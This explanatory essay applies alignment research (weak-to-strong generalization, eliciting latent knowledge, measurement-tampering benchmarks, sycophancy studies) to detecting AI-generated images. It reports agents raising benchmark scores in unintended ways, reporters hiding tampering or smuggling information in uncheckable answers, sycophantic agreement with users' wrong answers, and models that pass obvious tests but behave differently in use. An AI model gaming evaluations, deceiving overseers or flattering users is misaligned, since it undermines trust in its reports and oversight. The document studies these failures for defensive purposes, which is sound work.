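In 2023, a team at OpenAI studied the problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

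$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained with true labels 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points, or half the gap. A student that only copies its supervisor recovers nothing, and one that does worse than its supervisor recovers a negative share. Calculating the share requires true labels, so researchers can do this on their test problems, but the agency can't on its untraced pictures.

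*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) argues that a student can outperform its supervisor because some examples contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. Suppose a supervisor recognizes fakes only by garbled lettering, and many of those fakes also carry a faint noise trace that only the student can detect. The student may learn to associate the trace with the label "fake" and flag other pictures that have it, even if their lettering is perfect. But a student that looked only for garbled lettering would fit the supervisor's labels even better.

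Which of these the student learned varied a lot between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the student and supervisor were close in size but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

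The image test is closest to the work of a detector. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs to train a student built on a newer model, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. The same student trained on true labels reached 74.9%, so training on AlexNet's labels closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that result.

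Burns and colleagues could often improve on these results by training the student to trust its own confident answers. The training target became a mix of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, with up to 75% of the weight on the student's answer. At that weight, if the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 60% and the student leans toward "no", which counts as 0%, the target is 0.25 × 60%, or 15%. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method assumed that half of the answers were "yes", which suited these balanced tests. A newsroom where 1% of pictures are fake would have to change that assumption, and to do so it would need to know how common fakes are among its pictures.

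### What the student copies

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes can matter as much as their number. Burns and colleagues compared two equally accurate sets of labels for science questions. When the wrong labels were random, the student model was much more accurate than its labels, because it could find no pattern in the mistakes. When the mistakes followed a rule the student could easily reproduce, it improved little on its labels.

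In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match the supervisor's labels just by repeating the opinion, and it recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the hint. The researchers see this as a warning because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think.

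Longer training can also make the student less accurate. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required true labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early on, but further training could undo the gain.

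More labels don't necessarily help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, a student trained briefly on weak labels does not approach the right answer as the number of labels grows, because the labels' bias remains.

### When the new cases are different

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labeled the same kind of material it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label 19 kinds of corrupted photographs. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student did worse than its supervisor.

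They also ran a test on microscope images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. The supervisor learned from some hospitals' images and then labeled images from another hospital. The table shows accuracy for this test and three others. The improved student learned from three supervisors instead of one.

| Images | Supervisor | Plain student | Improved student | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
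| Photographs, no change of material | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Tissue, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The plain student recovered about 61% of the gap on familiar photographs but only 3% on tissue from a new hospital. The improved student first trained on pictures that all three supervisors labeled the same way, then learned how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one was best. It still remained 24 percentage points below a student trained on true labels from the new hospital. For a detector of forged scans, this suggests that getting some scans of known origin from each new hospital would help more than a better way to use doubtful labels.

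Correct labels on easy cases don't guarantee that a model will do well on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy, the models improved on puzzles overall but did no better on hard ones than before. But on language questions, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the rest.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests make such methods look too good. The tests tend to have equal numbers of true and false items, a definite answer to every question, and no feature more noticeable to the model than truth. When the researchers built datasets without each of these properties, no method reliably did well on any of the three challenges, whether it trained on easy cases or used no labels at all. Authenticity work usually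 lacks all three properties, because fakes are rare in many settings, some lightly edited pictures have no clear answer, and a model can notice compression much more easily than a trace of AI generation.

A method can also fail because nothing leads the model to single out the distinction people care about. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on training without labels, the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing.

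In 2026, Anthropic reported a much higher score on a small version of the weak-to-strong problem. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and Claude agents then reached 97% in five more. But The Decoder reported that the agents had access to an evaluation server and, in its headline, that the results later vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents sometimes raised their scores in unintended ways. An agency with untraceable pictures has no such server for finding out which method works.

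### The vault and the camera

Imitating a supervisor is especially dangerous when someone is trying to fool the supervisor. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many devices, and people watch the diamond through a camera.

The system includes a model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos they like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a copy or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect.

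To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

This training would not distinguish between two very different reporters. The direct translator reports what the model has inferred about the room. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

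| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber openly takes it | Empty stand | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" | None that anyone can trust |

Both reporters fit every label that people can confidently give, so accuracy on those cases cannot show which one the training has produced. If someone carelessly labels a case like the third one "yes", the human simulator fits the labels better than the other reporter.

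### Remedies and counterexamples

One remedy is to have a trusted person secretly tamper with the camera and then supply the correct label. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a very careful viewer, who thinks of every trick a person could devise. That reporter would pass all the staged tests and still fail to detect tampering based on physics that nobody understands.

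People could also use AI to improve their own understanding, through debate for example, and then label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a model to predict may take far fewer resources than training one to explain, so people's understanding could always lag behind what the predictor has learned.

Other remedies try to make the human simulator harder to learn without adding labels.

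| Remedy | Why it should help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer simple reporters | Simulating a person seems complicated | Translating a huge model's calculations could be more complicated still |
| Prefer fast reporters | Simulating a person seems slow | It may be quick enough on the training cases |
| Prefer reporters that use early steps of the calculation | The model works out the theft before the video | It may work out that people will be fooled before it works out the theft |
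| Penalize inconsistent answers | A simulator may contradict itself on related cases | It may learn to tell consistent false stories |

The third failure is easier to see if the robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber decides, so a reporter that looks for the earliest possible answer can output "yes" before anything has happened to the diamond.

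The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, gave 32 prizes to those that overcame every counterexample it had listed so far, and then described new counterexamples. One proposal used the example of a robber who raises a fake screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. Once the screen rises between two frames, a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the events have hardly changed. Training could penalize such jumps. But a model might store facts in a form where a tiny change, like adding the word "not", reverses the meaning, and then an honest reporter would jump as well.

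Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task. A bad reporter could earn the reward by hiding useful information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

These counterexamples show only that a remedy could fail in some conceivable model, so it may still work in existing ones. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they worry that methods that work today could fail soon after AI systems surpass people. Someone choosing a detector this year can reasonably use a remedy that fails only in the worst case, if experiments support it.

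### Experiments on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreated the vault as short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond object in a list, then a "robber" and a "protector" make changes. Three measurements check the list's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, for instance because a hard rock has replaced it and other code has faked the shine and the description.

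The researchers gave a language model 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements were always right and 20,000 in which they might be wrong. The 20,000 had no true labels, and in 10% of them all three measurements were falsely positive. The task was to score real diamonds higher than faked ones.

When the measurements disagree about a program, that suggests an attempt at tampering that only partly worked. In one method, the researchers used these programs to train a small classifier to recognize signs of tampering in the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to programs where all three measurements were positive. If successful tampering leaves similar signs, the classifier should detect it.

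Four methods beat simple training on the vault programs, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a model trained on the truth. Results were worse on other tasks. On stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, some simple methods ranked faked successes above real ones. None of the new methods beat the simple ones on code that passes its tests but may still be wrong, which the researchers consider the most realistic task. That task was also hard for the models in other ways, so its realism may not explain the failure.

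A similar method might help an organization that checks each picture with a detector, a watermark reader and a signed record. Pictures on which the checks disagree could reveal how forgers try to beat them. But the checks would also disagree on some legitimate pictures, for example because their generator adds no watermark. And a forger who beats all the checks on the first attempt leaves no failed attempts to learn from.

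### Where a detector's labels come from

A detector trained on human opinions could become a human simulator by learning to predict what looks fake to people. Suppose people label 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine pictures and get 20% of each wrong. If their mistakes are random, most labels are right for every kind of picture, and a good detector can learn the correct answers. If people instead mislabel all the fakes with natural-looking skin and all the genuine pictures with heavy retouching, the detector will learn those mistakes.

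| People's mistakes | Detector's true accuracy | Accuracy measured against people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Near 100% | About 80% |
| Always on the same kinds of picture | 80% | Near 100% |

The last column favors the worse detector, as in any test against expert opinion. Real mistakes probably fall between these extremes, since people differ but some fakes fool nearly everyone. Sometimes a detector can learn almost nothing from people's opinions. The Florida students, for example, called fake faces fake no more often than they called genuine faces fake.

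Training on items whose origin is known avoids this problem, because the labels are correct even for items that everyone misjudges by eye. The detector can still learn a shortcut, and field tests show that it may fail on new generators.

Staging the deception is a better remedy here than in the vault example. A person who tampers with the vault has to understand the trick, but an employee can make a fake with a generator and label it correctly without understanding what traces the fake contains.

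An organization can find out whether a detector predicts people's opinions or an image's actual origin by testing it on images that most people misjudge. It could collect, say, 100 fakes that most people accept and 100 genuine photographs that most people call fake. A detector that predicts opinions will get nearly all of these wrong, even if it does well on an ordinary test. If the detector gets most of them right, it has learned something besides what people think, though it could still be using a shortcut.

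### Errors and misreports

A purpose-built detector's only output for a picture is a score. When the score is wrong, the usual explanation is that the detector didn't learn the right distinction in training. Its internal activity may still contain more information than the score. Burns and colleagues found an example in language models. A small classifier, trained with true labels to read a model's internal activity, was right 72% of the time on average. That rose to 78% when the model had first been trained on weak (imperfect) labels, which was noticeably better than the answers of a model trained on weak labels. Training on weak labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's internal activity, but reading it still required true labels.

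A general-purpose chatbot can also fail by telling users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a small language model judge users' answers to one-digit additions. Before any further training, it wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 47.4%, although such sums should be easy for it. Anthropic lists sycophancy, along with deception, among common failures that researchers can now measure.

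Harris and colleagues also tested a remedy inspired by the vault problem. During training, they rewarded the model for agreeing with users, but told it each time how easily the person judging its answers could be swayed. Afterwards they told it that the judge could not be swayed at all, a case it had never trained on. The rate of wrongly accepted sums averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information. But only six of the nine training runs worked well. And because anyone can check a one-digit sum, the experiment doesn't show that the method works on questions where people cannot find the answer.

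The errors of ordinary authenticity detectors are well documented. Gemini's contradictory answers about watermarks show that a chatbot can misstate the result of a check. They don't show whether Gemini had the right result when it answered, and it would take the vendor's logs to find out.

Users without access to the logs can test for sycophancy with pictures of known origin. They ask about each picture in two separate chats, once without giving an opinion and once after stating the wrong answer as their own opinion. Some change is reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. But if the chatbot is regularly right without the opinion and wrong with it, it can evidently get the right answer from the picture but changes it to agree with the user.

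Such tests should look like ordinary work. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes deliberately artificial models that had several possible behaviors. Training changed which behavior appeared but did not remove the others. Nothing suggests that today's chatbots behave this way when they judge pictures, but a model that did could pass an obvious test and still give different answers in daily use.
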